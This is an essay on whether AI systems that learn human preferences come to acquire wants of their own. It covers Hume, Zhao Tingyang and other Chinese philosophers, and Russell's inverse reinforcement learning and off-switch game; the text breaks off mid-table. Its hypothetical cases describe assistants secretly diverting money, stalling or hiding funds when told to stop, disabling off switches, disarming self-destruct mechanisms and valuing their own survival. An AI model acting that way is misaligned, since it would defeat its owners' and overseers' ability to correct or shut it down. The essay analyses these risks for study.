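# Learning What Humans Want and Acquiring Human-Like Wants in AI Systems

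## Knowing a want, serving it and having it

Value alignment is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want, or with what is good for them. Most approaches require a system to learn a good deal about human wants, since it can't help users much without knowing what they want. Some philosophers, especially in China, fear that a machine that learns so much about human desires will develop similar desires of its own, for gain, status or survival. Whether they are right depends on the difference between knowing what somebody wants and wanting it, which people tend to blur when they talk about "teaching AI human values".

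A man who wants to be richer than his brother might have a software assistant manage his money, with access to his bank account and brokerage. He does not much care how rich he is. If both men lost half of what they own and he was still richer, he would consider it a good year. The assistant could relate to this want in four ways.

The assistant could merely predict the want. It then has a preference model, an internal representation that predicts what some person would choose or prefer, and it can forecast that the owner will turn down a safe bond whenever his brother's shares are rising. It could serve the want, which means choosing actions because they satisfy someone else's want. In that case, it buys whatever keeps the owner ahead of his brother. It could copy the want. A copied want is a human want that the machine takes over with itself in the human's place, so the assistant itself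 wants to be richer than others. Or it could hold a shared value, an outcome that both humans and the machine value, whoever benefits. For example, it might want both brothers to be secure in old age, as their mother does.

| The assistant | While the owner is away | When the owner asks it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| predicts the want | Makes no trades; keeps forecasting what he would choose | Stops, since it has no stake in going on |
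| serves the want | Trades to keep him ahead of his brother | Stops, if it serves what he wants now; has a reason to go on if it serves only the old want |
| copies the want | Moves gains into an account that it controls; treats the owner as one more rival | Has a reason to stall or to hide money, because stopping ends its lead |
| holds a shared value | Keeps both men solvent; passes up a trade that would ruin the brother | Stops if both are safe without it; otherwise has a reason to object or carry on |

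The entry for the serving assistant includes an "if" because wants change. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to stop trading because the brothers have made up. An assistant that serves him treats the request as evidence about what he wants. An assistant built only to keep him ahead has a reason to continue trading secretly, even if it wants no money for itself.

The kindest assistant in the table is not the most obedient one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this difference using two terms from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect motives but follows instructions and does not go rogue. A "sovereign" AI has motives so good that people could let it shape the future without keeping any power to correct it. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign AI may well be much harder to build, and he wants researchers to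 aim for something closer to corrigibility. He also points out that humans resist death and brainwashing without plotting to kill everyone. So an assistant's reluctance to stop is, by itself, poor evidence that it has copied its owner's rivalry.

Copying a want differs from sharing it when the want refers to the person who has it. The owner's want is "my money exceeds my brother's." When the assistant serves him, "my" still refers to the owner, but when it copies his want, "my" refers to the assistant. The mother's want, "both brothers are secure," has no "my," so a machine can adopt it and want exactly what she wants.

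### Belief and desire

Philosophers have long discussed the gap between knowing a want and being moved by it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued against the common view that reason and passion conflict in governing what people do. According to G. J. Mattey's commentary, Hume reasons that only a contrary impulse could cancel an impulse to act, and reason produces no impulses, so whatever holds a passion back must be something other than reason. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

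Later philosophers recast the point as one about "direction of fit". The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. A man goes round the shops with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

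The assistant's preference model is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, because it is meant to match the facts. If the model predicts that the owner will sell and he buys instead, the model is wrong and needs an update, even though it describes a desire. A doctor who knows that her patient craves a cigarette does not crave one as a result. The assistant likewise needs some further state besides its belief about the owner before it will make a trade. The same belief can serve very different states, since a swindler has to know what his victim wants just as a trustee has to know what the client wants. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked when one might properly complain that a machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston and could give him one, but won't.

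Not everyone accepts such a clean division. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the shopping-list picture as an account of what belief and desire are. The critics of Hume's view listed in PhilPapers' literature guide *Desire and Motivation* include "besire" theorists, who think that a single state can both describe the world and move a person to act.

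The larger challenge goes back to Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?*, a short Oxford University Press essay on machines far cleverer than people, describes the Kantian view that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that more knowledge ought to change one's desires, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. If so, knowing enough might change what a machine wants. A reader's comment under the essay disputes its account of both Hume and Kant. The commenter points out that Hume never denied that facts alter desires, since someone who wants gin stops wanting to drink what is in the glass on learning that it is gasoline. The commenter adds that, for Kantians, Kant's moral law is a formal requirement built into agency and does not direct anyone to a particular end.

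The comment seems right about Hume, and the gin example is useful. The wish to drink from that glass was an instrumental goal, one pursued only as a means to another goal. Learning about the gasoline removed that wish but did not change the thirst for gin. An assistant that learns new facts will drop and adopt instrumental goals all the time, and Hume's followers don't object to that.

But suppose the Kantians are right that some beliefs can move people without the help of a desire. *Moral Motivation*, an essay against Hume's theory, gives the example of a person who wants to do something but refrains because they judge it unjust. *Moral Motivation* also concedes that most beliefs don't motivate in this way. Believing that the airport train leaves soon, for example, does not by itself favour boarding it or staying off. "The owner wants to be richer than his brother" is the same kind of belief,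 because it describes the owner's psychology and not whether his being richer would be good. The beliefs that might move a Kantian machine are about what is worth wanting, and they would push it towards shared values or towards values that no human holds. Oxford University Press's essay raises the second possibility, in the form of a superintelligence that discovers some higher purpose in which people do not matter. That worry is real, but it is different from the worry that a machine will become envious by studying an envious owner.

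### Two meanings of "human values"

A machine "with human values" may be one that cares about what is good for people or one that wants things for itself as people do. The assistant that hopes to see both brothers secure is the first kind, and the one that wants to be richer than everybody else is the second. The phrase "value alignment" covers both. "Learning human values" is broader still, because all four assistants have learned what the owner values.

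Some researchers do want machines to have human-like motives of their own, so the ambiguity is more than careless wording. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes starting from humans' innate social and moral drives when designing a hypothetical "brain-like" AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad, human-like abilities). It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, provided that they have good prosocial motivations. The essay notes that nobody yet knows what code would produce those motivations. Human drives also include both affection for a brother and the urge to outdo him, so a designer who borrows from human nature has to specify which parts to use.

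Carlsmith thinks the motives that matter most for safety are motives to reject options for rogue behaviour, such as seizing control, and that these need not be especially human in form. Long before, McCarthy had doubted that intelligence required human motives at all. He thought that a Martian or a machine facing human problems would need intellectual machinery much like ours, but that human motivation has many accidental features that nobody would be inclined to program in. He thought intelligent behaviour did not require love or hate, though programmers could probably make a computer exhibit them.

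### What it takes to say that a machine has a motive

For this dispute, a motive is a state that steers a system's own choices across many situations, whether or not the system feels anything. A self-interested motive is a motive to gain resources, rank or continued existence for the system itself. Neither definition requires experience, which is consistent with a respected view in philosophy. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. It also cites Timothy Schroeder's remark that on the standard theory a desire is a desire whether or not it enters consciousness.

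Their main example is a character in Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model. The character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character visited every resident to invite them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. Knowing the goal lets an observer explain these conversations, which would otherwise seem unrelated, and make a fair guess about what the character will do the next day. The observer can do this without settling whether the character was looking forward to the party.

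McCarthy's test is similar. Ascribing a want to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He applied this test liberally enough to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. But he reserved a more demanding kind of self-awareness for systems that can represent themselves with an "I", treat that "I" as one actor among others, and apply words such as "wants" to it. A machine can predict or serve its owner's want without this self-awareness. To copy the want, however, it does seem to need some representation of itself as a possible owner of money, which a thermostat lacks.

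Others hold the hedonic theory of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and a machine that feels nothing therefore has no desires. Readers who accept this theory can instead use the term "quasi-desire", from David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-desires something if one can sensibly interpret its behaviour as desiring it, whether or not the desire is genuine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, cautions that developers train language models to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation. This caution also applies to motives, because one would expect such a model to produce sentences that sound like wanting whether or not it wants anything.

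To say that the assistant has copied the owner's want is to claim little about feeling, but it does predict behaviour. It predicts that the assistant will divert money when nobody is looking, favour its own account over the owner's when it has to choose, and do so in markets it has never met before. If those predictions fail, the claim is false. One stated preference is not enough to support it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that in a range of recent language models, though not the very newest, the preferences that the models express fail to act as incentives. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports a tendency without overclaiming. Some models more often rejected changes to themselves after further training gave them new descriptions of themselves. The paper says that this does not imply consciousness. It also says that the study measured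 choices in hypothetical, one-step scenarios and did not test whether they carry over into action, so the result is evidence of something less than a motive.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models are disposed to act in stable enough ways to count as having desires.

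### Where a machine's motives could come from

Any motives a modern language model has come from training, rather than being programmed in directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two phases. In pretraining, developers give the model the beginning of an existing text, have it assign probabilities to what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the prediction. For example, given the opening of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model learns to make "way" more probable. This is imitation training, in which a system learns to reproduce what humans wrote or did. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using examples, ratings or rewards. A reward is a score for an output, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score shapes the model,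 but it does not follow that the model wants the score.

Many envious brothers appear in pretraining text. To predict that text well, a model has to represent how envy affects what people say and choose, which gives it something like the assistant's preference model. Post-training then rewards the model for being useful to the user, which looks more like serving. But the pretraining text also teaches the model to write in the first person as the envious brother, and to sustain a persona, a stable character that a language model produces. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a human concept without being moved by it, but adds that human concepts are more likely to end up structuring a system's motives when it has them this early in its development.

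The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang warns that giving AI human desires and values would make it dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, holds that a machine can learn what people prefer and act on it without acquiring wants of its own. Others would give machines human-like care for others, so that they hold good values as their own. Still others argue that a capable system may seek resources and resist being switched off as instrumental goals, even without human-like wants.

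## The warning against giving AI human desires

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* in a Chinese journal on the philosophy of science in January 2019. He argues that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity. On his view, a machine could outdo every human at chess and medicine without threatening anyone, as long as it never examined the rules it runs on.

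Zhao argues that the danger begins when a machine can reflect on its own system, because it would then know how to remake that system with new rules. If it also invented a general-purpose language as capable as human natural language, it could do anything it wanted. He thinks the worst danger would come from an AI able to learn what people desire, feel and value, since "all hostilities are based upon human desires and values".

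### What Zhao means by self-consciousness

Qin Zizhong (2022), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence"), quotes the central passage of Zhao's Chinese text, which gives human consciousness two advanced functions. It can express each thing and everything, so that anything can become an object of thought. It can also make itself an object of thought, which lets people analyse the rules by which they think and find the limits of those rules. Such reflection requires more than information about one's own state, which a laptop has when it reports a low battery. A chess program has neither function. It may examine millions of positions, but it doesn't consider whether to go on playing chess. Zhao thinks the whole secret of human self-consciousness lies in the ability to use language, which is why a machine's own language matters so much to him.

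Zhao took the argument further in a 2022 book about "Super Artificial Intelligence", which would surpass general AI and be conscious of itself. According to Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao thinks that a universal machine language would allow an AI to reinterpret, rebuild and redefine every program system. The "myth" of the title is the arrival of Super Artificial Intelligence, and the "elegy" is for the humans whose existence it would put at risk. Zhao holds that present AI has not reached this point because it is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that works through a fixed table of rules. He thinks such a machine cannot deal effectively with infinity or with itself.

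That last part is too strong as a claim about computing. Programs can read and rewrite their own code, and a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) can translate its own source code. Zhao's point still holds if it is about rejecting rules, because a compiler that translates itself does not evaluate whether it should be a compiler.

### Why human desires would make things worse

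In the book, as Zhou summarises it, a machine with free will could change its own programs and society's norms to suit its needs or its greatest benefit. The ability to change these rules would not by itself give the machine a reason to harm anyone. It would still need some basis for preferring one set of rules to another, so its actions would depend on what it needed and what it counted as a benefit.

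An AI that got its idea of benefit from people might inherit their quarrels. Someone who needs to be richer than his brother will compete with him for as long as the brother has any money, and resentment can keep a feud going after there is nothing left to win. Zhao's warning also covers values, which makes it harder to dismiss than a warning about greed, because people who wanted nothing for themselves have fought over religion and justice. A designer who filtered out envy and ambition but kept human convictions could still end up with a machine that had enemies.

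Zhao's warning is strongest for a machine that has acquired human desires and can also rewrite its own rules, because it could remove any rule that stops it from acting on its hostility. An envious machine that can't change its rules is a nuisance that its makers can probably contain. If a machine can change its rules but hasn't taken on human desires, it has no reason to fight anyone, assuming Zhao is right that hostility comes from those desires. The argument also requires "learn" to mean adopting human desires, not just knowing about them.

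Much work on value alignment treats human values as the standard a machine has to meet. Zhao worries that they could infect the machine, partly because he thinks the capacity he would deny to machines has already made humans dangerous. He finds humans paradoxical because reason and self-reflection have driven their progress, yet their relentless pursuit of knowledge and obsession with asserting their autonomy may lead them to push technology until they destroy themselves.

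Chinese philosophical traditions also make it easier to question human nature. Song points out in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans in a supreme position in the universe. All three teach people to restrain and examine themselves, because they hold that social good starts with individual self-cultivation. A philosopher with this background will not assume that human desires are worth copying as they stand.

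Similar thoughts had appeared before Zhao's paper. In July 2017, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017) printed an exchange in which an engineer asked the scholar Yu Hai about Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu replied that machines might be able to read people's preferences but, having no heart, would not understand why people love *Hamlet*. He thought nobody could yet foresee whether engineers would be able to give a machine such a heart, and he saw whether they should do so as a question of human survival or destruction. He was more hopeful than Zhao, trusting future humans not to let their own creation destroy them.

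A low opinion of human nature can also lead to enthusiasm for AI. The computer scientist Huang Tiejun, who later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a coming "superbrain". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, though he admitted he might be too optimistic. His hope depends on the machine not acquiring human pettiness, which Zhao fears it will.

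### Zhao's remedies

Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English readers to a long 2018 essay by Zhao, whom the title compares to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Zhao's near-term worries were a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. The long-term worry was a superintelligence that could end human existence, and Zhao proposed three safety conditions in response.

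He first wants boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligent machines do not compete for resources. This would help with a machine that needed electricity, a need that could cause conflict even without human desires. It would do little about a machine that had learned rivalry from people, because plentiful energy would not satisfy a machine that wants more than everyone else has.

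The second condition is a kind of self-destruct bomb that would go off if an AI system tried to modify its own programming. It targets the step in Zhao's argument where reflection turns into new rules. A designer would struggle to define what counts as a modification, because an AI system that wrote the code or training text for its successor could pass on its new rules without changing its own program. The bomb also works best on a system that does not mind being destroyed, so this remedy depends on keeping at least one human desire out. A system that had learned from people to fear death would have good reason to look for a way to disarm the bomb.

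Zhao's political condition is tianxia, "all under heaven", an old Chinese term he uses for a new kind of world order. Zhou describes it as a system that excludes nobody and secures peace and the shared interests of people across many cultures. Zhao thinks that only such a system could control capital and power and manage the world's technological risks, because it could use global authority to restrict dangerous conduct anywhere. Global reach matters because a self-destruct device protects nobody if a rival company or state leaves it out. But if human desires and values are behind all hostilities, including those between states, governments would have to overcome much of that rivalry before they could set up the order meant to protect people from rivalrous machines. Zhou hopes that the idea will work in practice as well as in theory.

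Zhao has also called for a halt to developing any AI that could reflect on itself. This is his most far-reaching proposal and the one that follows most directly from his argument, since a machine that cannot reflect would never rewrite its own rules. None of the four measures would by itself keep human desires out of a machine. The warning about desires seems to be mainly a reason not to build self-conscious AI, and much less advice on what to put into the AI that people do build.

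### The Berggruen dialogues

Zhao also took part in dialogues between Chinese philosophers and AI scientists, which the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, ran for about eighteen months from late 2017. The center asked participants what new technology was doing to the essence of humans, nature and machines, what ethical framework should govern relations between people and machines, and how the technology might change Chinese philosophy. It also asked which human values, if any, AI should contain or learn. The center's director, Bing Song, edited the resulting book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which was published in China in 2020. An English volume with nine of the philosophers' essays followed.

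The Confucian philosopher Gan Chunsong was horrified by the prospect of machines that could manage emotions and be aware of themselves. He wrote that nobody can predict how far conscious robots might define their own meaning in life and their own goals, or how they might use their physical and mental superiority to protect those interests. Like Zhao, he feared hostile machines, but Zhao's worst machine gets its reasons for fighting from people, while Gan's robot could fight for goals that no human has ever had. Keeping human desires out of the training would therefore not reassure Gan. If society does end up with conscious machines, he would rather they had feelings, above all family affection.

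Liu Fenghe, who writes from a Buddhist standpoint, doubts the premise that Zhao and Gan share. He holds that only Being, the ground of everything in the universe, can produce consciousness. In his view, human consciousness is a passing manifestation of Being and cannot create another consciousness, so machines will never have an independent one. Their apparent powers of perception and analysis only extend human ones. Liu traces the world's problems to human ignorance and egoistic pursuits, and he attributes the selfishness to people even when a machine does the damage. Treating anything other than these causes, he says, is like drawing water with a bamboo basket. He therefore thinks that people should ask what the ultimate value of being human is before they ask how to transplant human values into AI.

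Song's own view falls between these. She regards AI as a product of the human mind that exhibits only human values and human levels of consciousness. Like Zhao, she expects machines to take after people, but she concludes that people should become better role models, whereas he concludes that they should not build machines able to take after them. She writes in her essay that humans "may be the crux of the problem", and names zero-sum competition, the drive to maximise wealth and unbridled individualism as habits to replace. She proposes compassion and harmony as values for the new technologies.

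Her advice is good for people whether or not it makes AI safe, but as a safety measure it is slow. Language models learn from centuries of text, and a generation of kinder writers would add only a little to it. Developers can change the training data and which outputs they reward much faster than humanity can improve.

Other participants did not share Zhao's wish to prevent machine consciousness. Some philosophers argued that AI must be conscious before people can begin to interact sensibly with it or talk meaningfully about embedding human values in it. Fei Gai, who approaches the subject from Daoist religion, suggested that a superintelligence might join the immortals of Daoist tradition and help humans towards transcendence. Song cites this openness to other kinds of beings as one reason there is less panic about AI in China than in the West. Another reason she gives is that many Chinese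 philosophers do not believe machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence.

### Replies from other Chinese philosophers

The most direct criticism of Zhao comes from Qin Zizhong of Hainan University. Qin largely accepts Zhao's definition of self-consciousness but objects that Zhao does not show how an AI would become self-conscious or how anyone could test for it. This objection is fair. Zhao says what would follow if a machine could reflect on its own rules, but the two functions of consciousness offer little help in judging how likely that is or what to look for.

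Qin himself proposes that the missing condition is self-reflection, because he thinks computer languages can already express enough. He imagines a robot that can reach its goal by two routes, one safe and one with a 50 per cent chance of losing an arm. A robot that only maximises a goal fixed by its programmers takes no account of the arm. If the programmers let it revise some of its goals and learn for itself how to pursue them, it may come to choose the safe route. Qin considers this functionally close to a self-aware person's judgement.

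Qin then turns the idea into a test using an imaginary robot forest ranger called Azhi. Each of Azhi's options has a score for the task and a penalty for harm to the robot. One option earns 10 points but ruins Azhi's program, a penalty of 10, and Azhi fails the test if it always takes this option. Two milder options each total 5 points and lead to a second choice. There, one path earns 5 with no penalty, and the other earns 8 but damages the hardware, a penalty of 3. Both total 5, so the points alone do not decide the choice. If Azhi's self-written instructions favour the path without damage, Qin concludes that it has, at least functionally, an awareness of self-preservation. Azhi should also choose as an ordinary person would in its place.

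Qin says that this awareness arises in training and isn't put there beforehand, but his set-up gives Azhi from the start a scale of self-value that ranks its program above its body and its body above its arms. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the stairs would fit much the same idea. Qin supplies the test that Zhao left out partly by testing for something easier. His test could show that a system gives weight to its own survival, which is worth knowing, but not that it can examine its rules and reject them.

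Qin's discussion of desire raises a more serious problem for Zhao. Qin thinks a silicon machine cannot have human passions, which belong to living bodies. But a self-aware machine might develop "self-adapting reactions" to overheating, possible damage or a goal that has fallen behind schedule, and those reactions could burden or injure people even though the machine had learned nothing about human hatred. If so, Zhao's warning covers only some of the dangerous cases.

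Qin remains cautiously optimistic, but his reasons are weaker than his criticism. He cites Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths. From this he infers that humans, whose complexity took millions of years to evolve, will stay ahead of machines in overall ability. But the theorem does not show that people can prove what a machine can't. Qin also argues that an AI covering many fields will be worse in each than a specialised one and weaker overall than a person. The spread of general-purpose language models has made this harder to believe.

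Some Chinese writers who do not address Zhao place the danger outside human nature. Yuan argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, an essay based on Marx's theory of history, that the benefits and risks of AI come from its uses, which depend on a society's mode of production. On this view, a machine with no desires could still do great harm by serving the desires of its owners. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, fear that values may flow from machines to people. They describe a "reverse value alignment" that begins with deception about values, leads people to hand over their sovereignty and ends in a kind of colonisation.

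Others accept that machines may become conscious but deny that this would make them enemies. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony in a society of several intelligences. This bears on the last step of Zhao's argument, because even if all hostility comes from desires and values, it does not follow that they always lead to hostility. People with conflicting wants often benefit from cooperating. But cooperation is most beneficial between parties who need each other, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

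Han (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), objects to the general pessimism. He admits that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy people. But he argues that people become more intelligent as they invent and improve AI, and that they must now consciously promote their own evolution. Zhao could reply that more intelligent people may be just as prone to conflict.

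The argument over whether to keep machines at a distance has continued. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), rejects the view that superintelligence is simply the next and better tool. He sees a series of breaks, in which tools become agents and agents become knowers in their own right, until existence itself is in question. His view is close to Zhao's. Sun, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *哲学 AI* ("Philosophical AI"), instead criticise philosophy that seeks only to establish an "ontological isolation" between humans and AI, and they argue for a symbiosis of AI and philosophy. Two of the three work for Microsoft's AI business in Asia, so they have a professional interest in arguing for symbiosis.

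Some proposals fall between a ban and an embrace. Wang and Zhang, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, argue that not everything technically possible in AI should be done, and they recommend assessing projects in advance and adjusting course in stages. Wei (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to Choose a Course for AI Development"), suggests stopping at a "quasi-mind", halfway between a mindless tool and a conscious machine. This proposal would suit Zhao if such a system could interact with people without ever questioning its own rules, but it is not clear that a designer could guarantee that it would do the first without the second.

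Chinese AI scientists have also discussed consciousness, and their views are mixed. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and six colleagues that lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the sources of risk from artificial general intelligence. The same paper also recommends developing a consciousness similar to human consciousness, apparently meaning the ability to learn how to learn. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has speculated that developers would have to give a language model self-awareness to align it fully with humans. If so, full alignment would require what Zhao wants to forbid. Zhang thinks developers don't need to go that far, because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence.

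## The case that learning preferences creates no wants

Zhao's warning assumes that a machine that learns what people desire will come to desire it too. Stuart Russell rejects that assumption. He thinks people could lose control of advanced machines, but he blames the objectives people give them. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he complained that professional philosophers had read his book, talked to him for an hour or two, and still believed he feared machines spontaneously becoming conscious.

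Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People specify an objective, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he compared this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. A machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, also has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

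In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and then saying which life they would rather have. Of the four assistants that might manage the envious brother's money, Russell wants the one that serves the brother and keeps checking what he wants.

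### Why preferences and not values

In the TED talk, Russell spoke of "human values", but told the audience that he only meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. By the time of the book, he had switched to "preferences". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, whereas in economics and AI "value" measures how desirable anything is, such as a pizza. Russell wants the technical sense, and "preferences" has weaker moral connotations.

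Russell considers "putting in values" a mistake because nobody can write down the right ones exactly, and a powerful machine with slightly wrong ones could cause a catastrophe. He wants the machine to learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, and to treat its predictions as uncertain. This could mean billions of preference models. He doesn't find that number daunting, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote.

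The number of models also supports his case, though he doesn't spell this out. A machine that models two billion people will model many whose desires conflict, such as monks and gamblers, or opposing sides in a lawsuit. It can't adopt all of those desires, so modelling a desire has to be different from adopting it, at least in a machine of this kind.

Critics often ask Russell whose values he plans to install. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels prints Russell's reply to an essay arguing that humanity has no single set of values for AI to follow. Russell said that nobody he knows in the field thinks it does. He described a simple AI that maximises the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. If an action affected only people in China, their preferences would decide the matter, and the same would hold for Americans. An action that affected both groups would require trade-offs, as it would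 if the United Nations were making the decision.

### No stake in its own survival

Russell calls a machine that follows his first principle "purely altruistic". It places no intrinsic value on its own well-being or existence. It might still protect itself because it is useful to people, because its owner would have to pay for repairs, or because seeing it damaged might upset passers-by.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a duty of self-preservation, which ranks below the robot's duties to humans. Russell told 80,000 Hours that this law is unnecessary, because his own first principle already gives a robot a reason to survive if its survival is good for people, and otherwise people wouldn't want it to have such a reason. In the book he adds that any separate preference for survival would create an incentive that doesn't strictly match human well-being.

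In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the robot to an employee. Economists have long studied how employers can get good work from people who would rather be doing something else. Russell's robot "has no interests of its own", so its designer has no competing interests to overcome. But this is true of the design he proposes, and a machine built another way may have interests of its own.

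Two years before Zhao's article, the TED talk's host, Chris Anderson, raised the same worry about a machine that rewrites its own rules. He asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and then changing its own goals. Russell replied that the machine would become more certain only as it became more correct, and that its designers would make it interpret the evidence properly. This doesn't really answer the question, which was about goals. A better answer follows from his first principle. A machine that wants only to satisfy human preferences would adopt a new goal only if doing so would satisfy those preferences. Giving itself ambitions would fail that test, so being able to rewrite its rules would not give it a reason to do so.

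Russell does warn that even a program that cannot overwrite its own code might learn to persuade people to change it. He therefore wants designers to make sure that the machine has no incentive to change the critical parts of its code.

### Learning from wicked people

Russell argues that a machine can learn from human behaviour without learning to behave badly, as many people worry it will. He points out that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. He also describes a corrupt official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that copied him would take bribes too, but one that inferred his preferences would learn that he badly wants his children to have an education, and it would look for a way to help him that doesn't make other people worse off.

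This works because people's actions depend on their circumstances as well as on what they want. The official's want is decent, but his low salary and his position led him to pursue it by taking bribes. Once the machine has separated the want from the method, it can choose another method.

Russell admits that machines may need to treat people who actively prefer the suffering of others differently from everyone else. A machine, like a criminologist, can understand cruelty without becoming cruel. But unlike a criminologist, Russell's machine has to work for the people it studies, so he needs a further rule about which wants it should serve.

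### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The technique behind Russell's third principle came out of research on insects. In 1997, he and two colleagues who studied how animals move thought of using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward, to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. But they didn't know what reward to use, because nobody knew what flies and cockroaches were optimising.

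In inverse reinforcement learning, a program starts with behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. One version begins with a probability for each possible purpose and updates these as evidence comes in. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell gives the example of a person who presses some buttons on a cash machine and takes the money. The obvious explanation is that they want cash. If they step back and do it again, an observer may suspect a trick to get round the withdrawal limit. If the observer then notices someone filming, the best explanation is that the person is acting in a film. The observer's beliefs about the person's purpose change twice, but neither change makes the observer want the money.

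But the technique doesn't determine what a robot should do with the reward once it has worked it out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) rejects the simplest plan, in which the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that did would have copied a human want. The paper instead gives the robot a permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and lets only its beliefs about that reward change.

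They then define a game in which a human and a robot both act and see each other's actions. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's reward function. The human knows this function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Both do better when the robot understands what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

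An example from their paper shows why teaching matters. A woman wants office supplies. She can make two items herself, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips. The robot can then tell that she prefers paperclips, but not by how much. If it began with no idea of her tastes, its best estimate is that a paperclip is worth 0.75 to her, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one paperclip and one staple. They are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but if the robot expects her to teach it, it infers that she likes both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each. It has learned about her preferences without acquiring any of its own.

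### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers, including Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their game, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to allow the action or press the switch.

Quanta Magazine illustrates the game with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. In a simplified version, the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the booking is worth +10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10.

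| The robot | If she would like the room (70%) | If she would not (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| books at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| asks first | +10 | 0, because she stops it | 7 |

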